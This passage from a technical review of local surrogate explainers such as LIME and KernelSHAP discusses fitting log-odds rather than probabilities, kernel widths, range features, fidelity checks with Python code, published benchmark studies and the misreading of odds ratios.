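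Fitting a linear model to the probability instead of the log-odds makes the fit worse by an amount that depends on how much the log-odds vary across the neighbourhood. If the log-odds are exactly linear and x has a probability of 0.9, a linear fit to the probability has an R² of about 0.93 when the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, the second-order formula gives 0.76 and numerical integration gives 0.84, so the formula already underestimates R² at that width.

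The type of classifier is also a clue. Logistic regression, naive Bayes and two-class gradient boosting add contributions in log-odds. A random forest averages the probabilities of its trees, so its contributions add up in probability. If every tree in a forest split on only one feature, the probability would be an exact sum of one-feature functions, and taking the log-odds would introduce interactions. For a confident forest, it's worth running the paired check on both p and ℓ, which takes no extra queries.

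### Interactions that reverse a sign

The interactions so far changed only the size of a coefficient. Now suppose a table has two columns, and a column 1 value within x's range adds 1 to the log-odds if column 2 is also within x's range and subtracts 1 otherwise. At x, column 1 supports the class.

With on/off range features and LIME's default sampling, the coefficient of column 1 is (1 − a)/(1 + a), where a is three times the kernel weight of a copy with one column out of range. At the default kernel width of 1.06, a is 1.92 and the coefficient is −0.32. The coefficient is positive only at widths below 0.67.

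Garreau and von Luxburg saw the same kind of reversal when they explained a kernel regression trained on wine data, where one coefficient changed sign as the kernel width changed. They call this worrying and suggest large widths, for which the coefficients stabilize. In the two-column example, however, the coefficient of x stabilizes at −0.5, which has the wrong sign. Stability under changes of width is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

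They also state that all the coefficients go to zero as the kernel narrows, and their plots show this. That can't be true of least squares without a penalty, because their formula for a linear classifier doesn't contain the kernel width. In the two-column example, the unpenalized coefficient approaches +1, the correct effect at x. The coefficients probably vanish because of the ridge penalty, which they left at λ = 1 in the experiments and which dominates once the weights are tiny.

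### Features that hide a linear effect

With tabular LIME's default range features, a surrogate can fail even when the log-odds are perfectly linear in the classifier's own inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg show that if the output being fitted is a sum of one-column functions, each coefficient equals the average of its column's function within x's range minus that function's average over the other ranges.

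This is reassuring for a classifier whose log-odds are additive, since each column's coefficient doesn't depend on the other columns. But the averages can cancel, which hides a column's effect. Take a column with values spread evenly from −10 to 10, a log-odds slope of 1, and x just above zero. With LIME's default four ranges, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and x lies in the third range. The other three averages have a mean of −0.83, so the coefficient is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five ranges, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and x lies in the middle range, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear function of ten columns, where changing the number of ranges from four to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

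Even with four ranges, the fit is poor when x is in an inner range. If this column is the only one and all copies have equal weight, the surrogate explains about 6% of the variance of the log-odds. The on/off feature has the same value for copies far below x's range as for copies far above it, and the differences between these copies account for most of the variation. If x were in an outer range, the surrogate would explain 57%.

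All inputs in the same combination of ranges also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, so the surrogate can't match the classifier at every one of them. Two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a range boundary can get very different explanations. Using more ranges makes the region covered by each combination smaller, but using the numerical columns directly avoids the problem.

Han and colleagues give an extreme case in which removing a feature fails to show its effect. If the log-odds are ℓ = sin(πu) and x is at u = 1, setting u to 0 leaves the log-odds at zero, so an explainer that only keeps or removes the feature gives it a coefficient of 0. The slope at x is −π, which small changes to u would have revealed.

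### Copies centred away from the input

Using numerical columns in LIME creates a problem with location. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a simplified tabular LIME in which the copies come from a normal distribution around the training mean μ, with standard deviation σ, and the kernel then favours those close to x. Write ν for the kernel width, with weights exp(−D²/(2ν²)). The weighted copies again follow a normal distribution, with

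centre (ν²μ + σ²x)/(ν² + σ²) and variance ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²)

When the user turns off binning of continuous features, LIME draws samples around the training mean and weights them by their closeness to x. The centre of the weighted samples lies between the mean and x, and a wide kernel leaves it close to the mean. With ten standardised columns and the default kernel width, the centre is only 15% of the way from the mean to x, so the surrogate describes the average input more than the one it's supposed to explain. Setting `sample_around_instance=True` moves the centre to x.

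In the simplified version, which still codes each column by range, the displaced centre can also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. This happens when the centre falls exactly in the middle of x's range, because the average value inside the range then equals the average outside it. With μ = 0, σ = 1, a range from 0 to 0.674 and x at 0.5, it happens at ν = 0.70. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on the function 10u1 − 10u2, whose slopes are equally steep. At ν = 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and at ν = 0.53 the second was zero. Their later analysis found that, with the software's default weights, no kernel width can do this to a linear function.

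Even copies centred on x can be irrelevant. Suppose two columns, u1 and u2, are always equal in real data, as when a table lists the same length in two units and the analyst standardises both. Classifiers with log-odds of 2u1, 2u2 and u1 + u2 then return identical predictions for every real input. A surrogate's coefficients can distinguish these classifiers only if it is fitted to copies in which the columns differ, and such copies never occur in real data. Those coefficients may be useful to a developer who wants to know how the program works, but may not be to a loan applicant who can't change one column without the other. For the applicant, the two columns should form a single interpretable feature.

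### Variety in the queries and digits in the answers

A linear surrogate with d features and an intercept needs at least d + 1 different copies. If it has exactly d + 1 and they separate the features, it fits them all perfectly whatever the classifier outputs, so the residuals are all zero and can't be used to detect misfit. OpenAPI solves this problem for exact recovery by adding an extra equation. An approximate surrogate needs many more than d + 1 copies for the same reason.

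Even a large sample can leave gaps near x. LIME for text deletes a random number of words from each copy of the text, so on average one copy in d lacks exactly one word, where d is the number of distinct words. For a text with 100 distinct words, 5,000 copies include about 50 that lack only one word, an average of half a copy per word. About 60% of the words are never the only word deleted. An extra 100 queries, each deleting a different word, would fill these gaps, but narrowing the kernel would not.

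Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem on default tabular LIME, like the bound for images, is impractical for choosing the number of copies. For ten columns, a classifier output between −1 and 1, and an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, it requires about 3 × 10²⁰ copies. It also assumes a bounded output, so any probabilities of 0 or 1 need clipping before taking log-odds.

Curvature sets an upper limit on the useful width of the neighbourhood, and rounding sets a lower one. Across the neighbourhood, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about h‖∇ℓ‖. For an R² of 0.9, curvature limits this spread to 0.47‖∇ℓ‖²/‖H‖, which is 0.47 if ‖H‖ equals ‖∇ℓ‖². If the service reports probabilities to two decimals, each rounding step at p = 0.9 is about 0.11 in log-odds, so a spread of 0.47 covers about four steps. At p = 0.99, a single step is 1.11. Any neighbourhood narrow enough for the linear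 model is then too narrow to produce reliable differences in the reported probability, and the analyst needs more digits.

The classifier's probabilities don't have to be well calibrated, that is, events given a probability of 0.9 don't have to happen 90% of the time. Platt scaling, a common correction, replaces the log-odds ℓ with aℓ + b. This multiplies every log-odds coefficient by a and leaves R² unchanged, so miscalibration that Platt scaling corrects doesn't affect whether the surrogate is faithful to the classifier. The correction can change the R² of a linear fit to the probability p, because it changes p nonlinearly.

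### Limits that no fitting method removes

Han and colleagues treat eight explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, as approximations of the same black box that use different neighbourhoods and losses. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that any surrogate of the chosen type can achieve. However well a surrogate fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood of x is at least D.

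The proof takes the input where the surrogate's error is largest and uses the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. The largest error on the line is at least D, because D is the smallest worst-case error any surrogate can achieve. The theorem shows that calling an explanation faithful means little until the analyst states the neighbourhood. It doesn't show that local surrogates fail locally, because the line may extend far from x. If the black box itself is linear on the fitted scale, D is zero and the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error.

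Han and colleagues propose choosing an explainer that recovers the black box whenever the black box belongs to the surrogate's class. For logistic regression, a log-odds surrogate with normal perturbations passes this test, while a linear fit to the predicted probability does not. Setting features to zero recovers each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value at x, which measures the feature's contribution to the log-odds rather than the log-odds' sensitivity to it.

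Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the classifier could plausibly be. By this definition, gradients are uninformative when the classifier could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when the classifier could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative.

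The gradient of the log-odds at x, ∇ℓ(x), does not constrain ℓ even a short distance away if there is no limit on how sharply ℓ can bend. If the second derivative never exceeds M in magnitude in any direction, Taylor's theorem limits the tangent's error at distance r to ½Mr². With M = 0.5 and r = 1, the log-odds lie within 0.25 of the tangent. A list of coefficients therefore supports conclusions about the classifier's behaviour near x only if it comes with a curvature bound or with residuals measured over a stated neighbourhood. Residuals are more practical, although they cover only the perturbed copies of x that the explainer drew.

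When curvature makes a linear surrogate unfaithful, a more flexible one may help. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines sampling designed to keep the copies local with a piecewise linear surrogate, so it does not assume local linearity or independent features. The pieces can represent a bend that a single linear function would average out. But the reader then has several sets of coefficients to interpret, and each piece needs enough copies of its own.

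Even a surrogate that fits the classifier closely may miss what makes the classifier accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the R² of surrogates fitted to regression networks on synthetic and real data. Some surrogates matched the network closely but lost the network's accuracy gains over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. These tests concerned numerical predictions rather than log-odds, but the same thing can happen with a classifier. A surrogate with an R² of 0.95 leaves out 5% of the variance, which may include the patterns that made the network more accurate than a simpler model.

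## Testing a fitted surrogate

It makes sense to run the quickest checks first. One set of fresh copies is enough to compute three scores. Repeated runs and a sweep of kernel widths take a little longer. A trial on a classifier with known coefficients tests the explainer itself.

### Three scores from fresh copies

The function below takes the black box's log-odds `l`, the surrogate's predictions `fit` and the proximity weights `w`, all for copies not used to fit the surrogate.

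```python
def scores(l, fit, w):
    p, q = 1 / (1 + np.exp(-l)), 1 / (1 + np.exp(-fit))
    mean = np.average(l, weights=w)
    r2 = 1 - (np.average((l - fit)**2, weights=w)
              / np.average((l - mean)**2, weights=w))
    error_p = np.sqrt(np.average((p - q)**2, weights=w))
    agreement = np.average((l > 0) == (fit > 0), weights=w)
    return r2, error_p, agreement
```

**Held-out weighted R².** LIME returns an R² with each explanation, but it computes this on the same copies it used to fit the surrogate, so the value is too high when there are few copies per feature. If the log-odds had no linear relationship to 100 features, a fit to 200 equally weighted copies would still have an R² of about 0.5 on those copies. On fresh copies, the R² would be around −1, which is worse than always predicting the average. A large gap between the two values means the explainer needs more copies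 or fewer features. If both values are low, the surrogate is probably too simple for the neighbourhood. R² can also be low because the log-odds hardly vary in that neighbourhood, so the typical residual matters too.

**Error after conversion to probability.** A log-odds residual of 1 can mean a gap between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, or between 0.9991 and 0.9997. A surrogate can therefore have a poor R² on log-odds and still predict every probability closely, or the reverse. In the interaction example from the section on weighted least squares, R² is 0.78 on log-odds and 0.62 on probability. The typical error in probability is 0.048, and 93% of the squared error comes from the copy with both features removed, where the surrogate gives 0.869 and the black box gives 0.731. Surrogates often fail this way, with a small average error concentrated where the classifier is least certain.

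**Agreement on the predicted class.** This score needs a baseline, because a surrogate that always gives the commonest label can agree with the black box most of the time. With a cut-off of 0.8 in the same example, the black box rejects only the copy with both features removed. The surrogate accepts all four, so its weighted agreement is 89%, exactly what a rule that accepts everything would get. (For a cut-off c, the code should compare log-odds with ln(c/(1 − c)) instead of 0.)

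One model that Nanavati and Prasad tested seems to have given every input the same label. On copies of breast cancer records, before they balanced the classes, its precision and recall, averaged over the two classes, were 0.475 and 0.5. A model that always gives the same label gets those values when 95% of the copies have that label.

With three or more classes, a pairwise surrogate is easier to check than a one-versus-rest surrogate because the sign of its output shows which of the two classes it ranks higher.

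### Repeated runs

The next check is to rerun the explainer with different random seeds and compare the results. The explainer fails if coefficients change sign or different features reach the top of the list. The standard errors discussed earlier predict how much the coefficients should vary, but repeated runs also reveal unstable feature selection.

A common measure of the overlap between two feature lists is the Jaccard index, the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6 = 0.67.

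Nanavati and Prasad used this index to compare CLIMAX with LIME, BayLIME and s-LIME. They trained random forests on four tabular datasets and explained ten inputs from each, with 20 runs per input and between 500 and 2,500 copies per run. CLIMAX had a higher average overlap than the other three methods on all four datasets.

For this comparison they chose CE-CLIMAX with extra copies from the mixture of normal distributions because it had been the most stable of their own variants, which gives it an advantage in another test of stability. They also limited s-LIME to 1.5 times its initial number of copies, which restricts it because it is designed to keep sampling until the order of the features settles.

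The overlap expected by chance depends on the number of features. Two random top-five lists have an average index of 0.47 for the diabetes data, which have 8 features, and 0.09 for the ionosphere data, which have 34. An index of 0.6 would therefore be unimpressive for diabetes but good for ionosphere.

An explainer can also be stable without being faithful. One that returned the same five features for every input would have a perfect index of 1. Nanavati and Prasad conclude that CLIMAX is more faithful as well as more stable, but the overlap test doesn't measure how well an explanation matches the forest. Their precision and recall figures come closer to measuring this. The mixture version scores lower on them than simple repetition of the rarer class on all four datasets (for example, 0.85 against 0.95 for precision on breast cancer), though repeated copies may inflate the 0.95.

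Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found a similar separation between stability and accuracy in their study of 20 datasets. They added noise to the inputs of logistic regressions and measured how much the explanations changed. LIME's average score was 2.17 and SHAP's was 0.17, with lower scores meaning more stable explanations. With standardised columns, LIME's explanations were still closer than SHAP's to the reference values on all three of the study's accuracy measures.

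### A sweep of kernel widths

An analyst who has stored the perturbed copies and their log-odds can refit the surrogate at several kernel widths without querying the classifier again. If a coefficient changes sign between widths, the surrogate has clearly failed, because the explanation depends on an arbitrary setting. If a coefficient steadily grows or shrinks as the width increases, that suggests curvature in the log-odds or an interaction between features.

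The interaction example shows why the width with the highest R² isn't necessarily the best. In the table, w is the factor by which the effective weight changes for each missing feature. With tabular LIME's default settings, w was 1.92.

| w | φ1 | φ2 | Weighted R² | Typical residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
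| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Removing feature 1 from x lowers the log-odds by 1, and removing feature 2 changes nothing. The coefficients of the narrowest fit are close to both effects. But an analyst who tried only the last three widths and kept the one with the highest R² would choose w = 2, where the coefficients are furthest from these effects. R² rises there because the main effects of the features vary more across a wide neighbourhood, not because the surrogate describes x better.

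Narrow kernels have another problem, which is that most copies end up with almost no weight. The effective number of copies is approximately

n_eff = (Σ π(z))² / Σ π(z)²

For a text with 100 distinct words, LIME's 5,000 copies have an effective sample size of about 3,300 at the default width of 0.25, 820 at 0.05 and 160 at 0.01. With 100 coefficients and an effective sample size of 160, a surrogate can have a high R² on the copies it was fitted to and still predict new ones poorly, so the sweep should also measure R² on copies that weren't used in the fit.

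*Beyond Linear Surrogates* tests LIME at several widths on real data. It measures the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's output and the black box's probability at 50,000 test points around each input. For a naive Bayes classifier on the Wine dataset, LIME's RMSE was 0.009 at a width of 0.1, 0.652 at the default width and 0.848 at a width of 4.

The last two values are worse than a surrogate that always outputs 0.5 could produce, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and its RMSE could not exceed 0.5. This may be partly because LIME draws copies from the whole feature space and reweights them, while the test points come directly from a ball around the input. The test therefore partly measures how well the linear model extrapolates.

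The low error at the narrowest width is also weak evidence of a good fit, because the black box's output may hardly vary there, and a constant would then do almost as well. An RMSE has to be compared with the spread of the output, a comparison that R² already includes.

The study also helps separate the effect of sampling from that of the surrogate's shape. LEMON, another linear explainer, draws its copies from a ball around the input, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's on average. The paper's own method uses the same sampling but fits a piecewise linear surrogate, which reduced the error by a further 32%.

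### A classifier with known coefficients

Unlike the checks above, the logistic regression test from the section on weighted least squares compares the coefficients with known correct values. An explainer that fails this test is hard to trust on a neural network.

The correct coefficient depends on what the explainer estimates. If w_j is the regression's coefficient for column j, the explainer's coefficient should be close to the value in this table.

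| Explainer, fitted to log-odds | Known answer for column j |
|---|---|
| LIME with numerical columns | w_j × the column's standard deviation |
| LIME with default ranges | w_j × (the column's average in x's range − its average over the other ranges) |
| KernelSHAP | w_j × (x_j − the background average) |

The pattern of errors helps the analyst find the cause. Coefficients that are all shrunk by a similar factor suggest that the ridge penalty is too strong. If R² is almost 1 but the features come out in the wrong order, the analyst may be comparing the coefficients with the wrong known answer.

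The study by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues is the largest test of this kind among the works discussed here. They trained logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 tabular datasets and passed a log-odds function to LIME and SHAP, with 5,000 samples each. For logistic regression, they took the true importance of column j to be its term in the log-odds, w_j·x_j. For naive Bayes, which models each column with a normal distribution per class, the corresponding term is

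ln [N(x_j; μ_j, σ_j) / N(x_j; μ′_j, σ′_j)]

where N is the normal density, μ_j and σ_j belong to the class being explained, and μ′_j and σ′_j belong to the other class. The terms and a constant add up exactly to the log-odds.

They also tested local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one column's value in x with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the absolute explanation scores and the absolute true terms. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives averages over the 20 datasets for three ways of scaling the columns.

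| Model | Scaling | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Standard | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression | Min-max | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression | Robust | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
| Naive Bayes | Standard | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes | Min-max | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes | Robust | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

Standard scaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Min-max scaling puts every column between 0 and 1, and robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the first and third quartiles.

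The averages combine very different results. With standard scaling and logistic regression, LIME's correlation ranged from 0.048 on the Donors dataset to 0.811 on Breast Cancer, and SHAP's ranged from −0.301 on Insurance to 0.898 on Banknote. The scores also varied widely between inputs in the same dataset.

### Why exact linearity did not ensure recovery

These correlations understate how well LIME recovers the model's slopes, because they compare its estimates with w_j·x_j. With numerical columns, LIME estimates a slope. The log-odds of a logistic regression are exactly linear, so that slope is the same for every input, while w_j·x_j also depends on how far x_j is from zero. Even an explainer that recovered every slope perfectly would therefore not score 1. If the slopes and the standardised values both follow normal distributions and there are many features, its expected rank correlation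 is only about 0.7.

The terms also depend on where each column has its zero. Take a logistic regression for loan approval with

ℓ = −3 + 0.05 × age + 0.2 × years in job

and an applicant aged 30 with 6 years in the job. Their log-odds are −0.3. Moving the zero of a column changes its term and the intercept, but the slopes and all the predictions stay the same.

| Zero point of each column | Intercept | Age term | Job term | Total |
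|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original zero | −3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Mean (40 and 5 years) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Minimum (18 and 0 years) | −2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

Age counts for the applicant in the first row, counts against them in the second, and ranks below the job term in the third. Each choice of zero gives a different decomposition, although Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues describe their terms as the only one that the model uses. A contribution is well defined only relative to a stated baseline, such as the average applicant.

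This probably explains most of LIME's fall from 0.497 to 0.150 under min-max scaling. Tabular LIME standardises the columns or divides them at their quartiles, so its explanation of a given classifier should hardly depend on the original scaling, but the reference values do change. The researchers retrained the logistic regressions after each scaling, which also altered the slopes somewhat, but accuracy barely changed.

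The naive Bayes results support this explanation. Shifting and rescaling a column multiplies both of its normal densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, so the true terms don't change. SHAP's and LPI's correlations barely changed for naive Bayes, and LIME's changed much less than for logistic regression. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues did not explain why scaling mattered for only one type of model.

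SHAP should do better than LIME, because its values equal the true terms whenever the background average is zero. The study doesn't state which background rows were used for SHAP, but the results suggest a background close to the median. Robust scaling puts the median at zero, and with it SHAP's correlation was 0.977 on Breast Cancer and 0.985 on Pima Indians. In Spambase, most columns are word frequencies with a median and minimum of zero, so both robust and min-max scaling keep their median at zero. The correlation there was 0.967 with robust scaling and 0.883 with min-max scaling, but 0.244 with standard scaling.

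For a logistic regression with standardised columns, the published formula for LPI reduces to −w_j·x_j, so its rank correlation with the true terms should be 1. But the reported average on Banknote, which has only numerical columns, is 0.778. The experiment must have differed from its description, perhaps by averaging absolute changes. The absolute level of the correlations therefore deserves some caution, and the study is weak evidence that LIME fails to recover linear log-odds.

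### True slopes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Cong and colleagues avoided the problem of the zero point by comparing the surrogate's slopes with the black box's true slopes. Their black boxes were ReLU networks and trees with a logistic regression in each leaf, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). Test accuracy ranged from 86.5% to 97.1%. They took the true slopes from the leaf's regression for the trees and from the parameters for the networks.

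In the test mentioned earlier, LIME's fit to the pairwise log-odds did far better with ordinary least squares than with ridge regression. The copies lay within 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸ of the image, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The error was the sum over all 784 pixels of the absolute differences between the estimated and true slopes.

The ridge formula from the section on weighted least squares shows how severe the shrinkage can be. If 5,000 equally weighted copies vary uniformly within a distance h of each pixel value, the feature's sum of squares is S = 5,000h²/3, and ridge multiplies the slope by S/(S + λ). With λ = 1, the factor is 0.14 at h = 10⁻² and 0.00002 at h = 10⁻⁴. The penalty therefore has to shrink with the neighbourhood, in proportion to h², and ridge's poor results aren't evidence against fitting log-odds.

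Even a distance of 10⁻⁴ was sometimes too large to stay within one linear region. When the black box was a network, a related method that changes one pixel at a time crossed into another region for 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the digits. This never happened with the trees. A much smaller distance can be lost to rounding, since adding 10⁻⁸ to a pixel value of 0.5 in single precision doesn't change it.

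A user who can only query the black box doesn't know its true slopes, so can't use them to help choose the distance. The user can instead try a range of widths, using fresh copies of the input.

Cong and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require knowing the slopes. They ranked the pixels by the size of their coefficients and altered up to 200 of them, setting pixels with positive coefficients to 0 and those with negative coefficients to 1. If the explanation is good, these changes should make the probability of the predicted class fall quickly. LIME did worse than most methods that could use the network's gradients, while OpenAPI did best most of the time. LIME fitted probabilities in this test, so its result can't be compared with the errors in the slopes. The test can also miss important pixels in images of digits, because most pixels are already 0 and setting them to 0 changes nothing.

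### What a high fidelity score can miss

Fidelity scores average the error over a neighbourhood, but a user reads the explanation as a statement about one input. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) proposes a second measure, called the relevance error. In its simplest form, it is the share of inputs that the black box labels differently from x when the features named in the explanation keep x's values and the others vary. If a loan approval is explained by the applicant's income and debt, and the black box would refuse 2% of similar applicants in the same income and debt bands, the relevance error is 0.02.

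One paper compared LIME with two methods of its own on 16 datasets, using ten inputs from each. Each explanation used five features and 5,000 perturbed copies of the input. The paper's methods force the surrogate to match the black box exactly at x, while LIME does not. LIME's average error over the neighbourhood was often lower, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other.

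On the Nomao dataset, LIME fitted the neighbourhood better than the exact optimisation method, with a fidelity error of 0.190 compared with 0.227. But when the features in LIME's explanations stayed fixed, 40.5% of the copies received a different label, compared with 22.5% for the exact optimisation method.

LIME's surrogate differed from the black box's output at x in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was more than 1 on a scale where the labels are −1 and +1, so the surrogate probably put x in the wrong class. The gap tended to be larger when LIME's fidelity error was lower relative to the constrained method's, with a correlation of 0.92.

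These surrogates fitted labels of −1 and +1, or regression outputs limited to that range. A linear function cannot easily follow the jump in the label at the decision boundary, so the gaps may be smaller for log-odds. Both the gap and the relevance error are easy to check. The gap at x is |ℓ(x) − fit(x)|, which is 0.22 in the interaction example. For the relevance error, the analyst can select the stored copies that keep the top features and count how many have a different label from x. If too few copies qualify, the analyst needs some extra queries with those features fixed.

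A surrogate can match a model closely and still predict the real outcome badly. In Eshbaugh's test on medical insurance costs, a neural network explained 87% of the variance in the real costs and an ordinary linear regression explained 78%. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions had an R² of 0.92 with the network, but explained only 67% of the variance in the real costs.

That last figure is lower than expected. Least squares is linear in its target, so on the same data the surrogate and the ordinary regression can differ only by the linear part of the network's errors. The gap between 78% and 67% would mean that this linear part accounted for about 85% of the network's squared error. This is possible for a poorly trained network, but part of the gap may come from how the study fitted or tested the surrogate.

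The paper's test on Californian house prices is more convincing. Eshbaugh trained a network on homes from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate was about equally faithful to the network in that range and in the top 10%, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. But it predicted real prices worse than the network in the middle range (RMSE higher by 0.199) and better in the top 10% (RMSE lower by 0.086).

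Eshbaugh's surrogates cover a whole dataset rather than one neighbourhood. For either kind, a high R² supports statements about the model, but testing whether the same features matter in the real world requires data on real outcomes.

### Does fitting the log-odds improve fidelity?

None of these studies isolates the effect of replacing probabilities with log-odds.

| Study | What the surrogates fitted | Main measure |
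|---|---|---|
| Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | Log-odds | Rank correlation with the true terms |
| Cong and colleagues | Pairwise log-odds for the slope test, probabilities for the pixel test | Distance from the true slopes, fall in probability |
| Nanavati and Prasad | Probabilities, by cross-entropy in CLIMAX | Overlap of the top five features |
| *Beyond Linear Surrogates* | Probabilities | RMSE in probability |
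| Koriche and colleagues | Labels or regression outputs | Fidelity and relevance errors |
| Eshbaugh | Regression outputs | R² with the network and with real outcomes |

A fair comparison would fit one linear surrogate to the probability p and another to the log-odds ℓ, using the same copies, features and weights and no penalty, and then measure both surrogates' errors in probability. Their R² values aren't comparable, because one is calculated on probability and the other on log-odds.

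Three of the small examples show that a surrogate fitted on either scale can have the lower error. The table gives the RMSE in probability, with the log-odds surrogate's predictions converted by the sigmoid.

| Black box | Log-odds surrogate | Probability surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 1 + 3z1 + 2z2 | 0 | 0.052 |
| ℓ = 1 + 3z1 + 2z2 − 2z1z2 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| p = 0.2 + 0.5z1 + 0.2z2 | 0.017 | 0 |

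(The second row uses the proximity weights from the section on weighted least squares. The other two weight all four copies equally.)

The interaction affects both surrogates in the second row about equally, although the probability surrogate also predicts a probability of 1.007 at x, which is impossible. On a real classifier, the comparison takes no extra queries, so an analyst can run it for each explanation instead of relying on a general rule about which scale fits better.

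## Reading and reporting log-odds coefficients

For an on/off feature, the coefficient φ_j is the amount that keeping the feature adds to the surrogate's log-odds when the other features stay the same. For a continuous feature, φ_j is the change in log-odds per unit increase in the feature. If LIME uses the numerical columns directly, that unit is one standard deviation, and dividing φ_j by the feature's standard deviation gives the change per original unit, such as a year or a euro.

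Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. The surrogate's odds are e^(φ0 + φ·z), so switching feature j from 0 to 1 multiplies them by

e^(φ_j)

which is called the odds ratio. A coefficient of 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 4.48, a coefficient of −1.5 gives 0.22, and a coefficient of 0 gives 1. If a continuous feature rises by c units, the odds ratio is e^(cφ_j).

The odds ratio describes the surrogate, and the black box's odds may never change by that factor. In the interaction example, feature 1 has a surrogate coefficient of 1.667, which gives an odds ratio of 5.3. In the black box, the feature multiplies the odds by 2.7 when feature 2 is present and by 20.1 when it is absent. The surrogate's 5.3 is a weighted geometric mean of these two factors.

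### An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities

In the spam example, "channel!" has a coefficient of 6.18, which is an odds ratio of about 483. The word raises the probability of spam from 0.17 to 0.99, so the comment is 5.8 times as likely to be spam with the word as without it, not 483 times.

Researchers often misinterpret odds ratios in their own data as ratios of probabilities. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, cite a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, 26% of which made this mistake. In a trial of subsidised malaria tests described in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, people offered the subsidy were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, but the odds ratio was 2.7.

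An odds ratio is close to the corresponding ratio of probabilities only when the outcome is rare. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, warn that odds ratios can mislead when the outcome occurs more than 10% of the time. Local explanations usually concern outcomes well above that threshold, because people mostly ask about the predicted class, whose probability is at least 0.5 when there are two classes and the cut-off is 0.5.

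The next table adds the same 1.5 to the log-odds at three starting points.

| Starting p | Odds | Odds × 4.48 | New p | Change in p | New p ÷ old p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0204 | 0.0915 | 0.084 | +0.064 | 4.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.48 | 0.818 | +0.318 | 1.64 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 220 | 0.995 | +0.015 | 1.02 |

In the last row, it's easier to describe the effect on the other class, whose probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0045, or by a factor of 4.4. Dividing the coefficient by four gives a quick upper limit on the change in probability, because the slope p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. A coefficient of 1.5, for example, can't change the probability by more than 0.375.

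### The case against log-odds for readers

Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Log Odds*, argue that even experts can't easily work out how a log-odds coefficient affects a probability. In their example, two people have predicted risks of 0.1 and 0.25, and a risk of 0.5 or more counts as high. Both are told that one more unit of some feature adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. That extra unit raises the first person's risk by 0.257 to 0.357, which is still low, and the second person's by 0.375 to 0.625, which is high. Neither could work this out from the coefficient without converting their risk to odds and back. The paper mistakenly gives 0.625 as the increase in the second person's risk, when it is the new risk.

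A follow-up paper from 2024, *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested the claim on people. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, JP Morgan. They received 46 responses and analysed the 36 from people who had completed the training questions and answered enough of the rest.

Each of the six test questions showed the coefficients of two models with two features, a logistic regression and a linear approximation to it. Participants weren't told what kind of model either was. They saw an input, both models' outputs and a change to one feature, and had to say whether each output would rise or fall and by roughly how much (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or "don't know").

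| Task | Advantage of the linear model (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the change | 3 to 16 percentage points |
| Size of the change | 23 to 50 percentage points |

When asked about size, people most often answered "don't know" for the logistic model, and wrong answers were the next most common. Most answers for the linear model were correct. When asked which model was easier to use, people most often said "neither", while 13 chose the linear model and one chose the logistic model.

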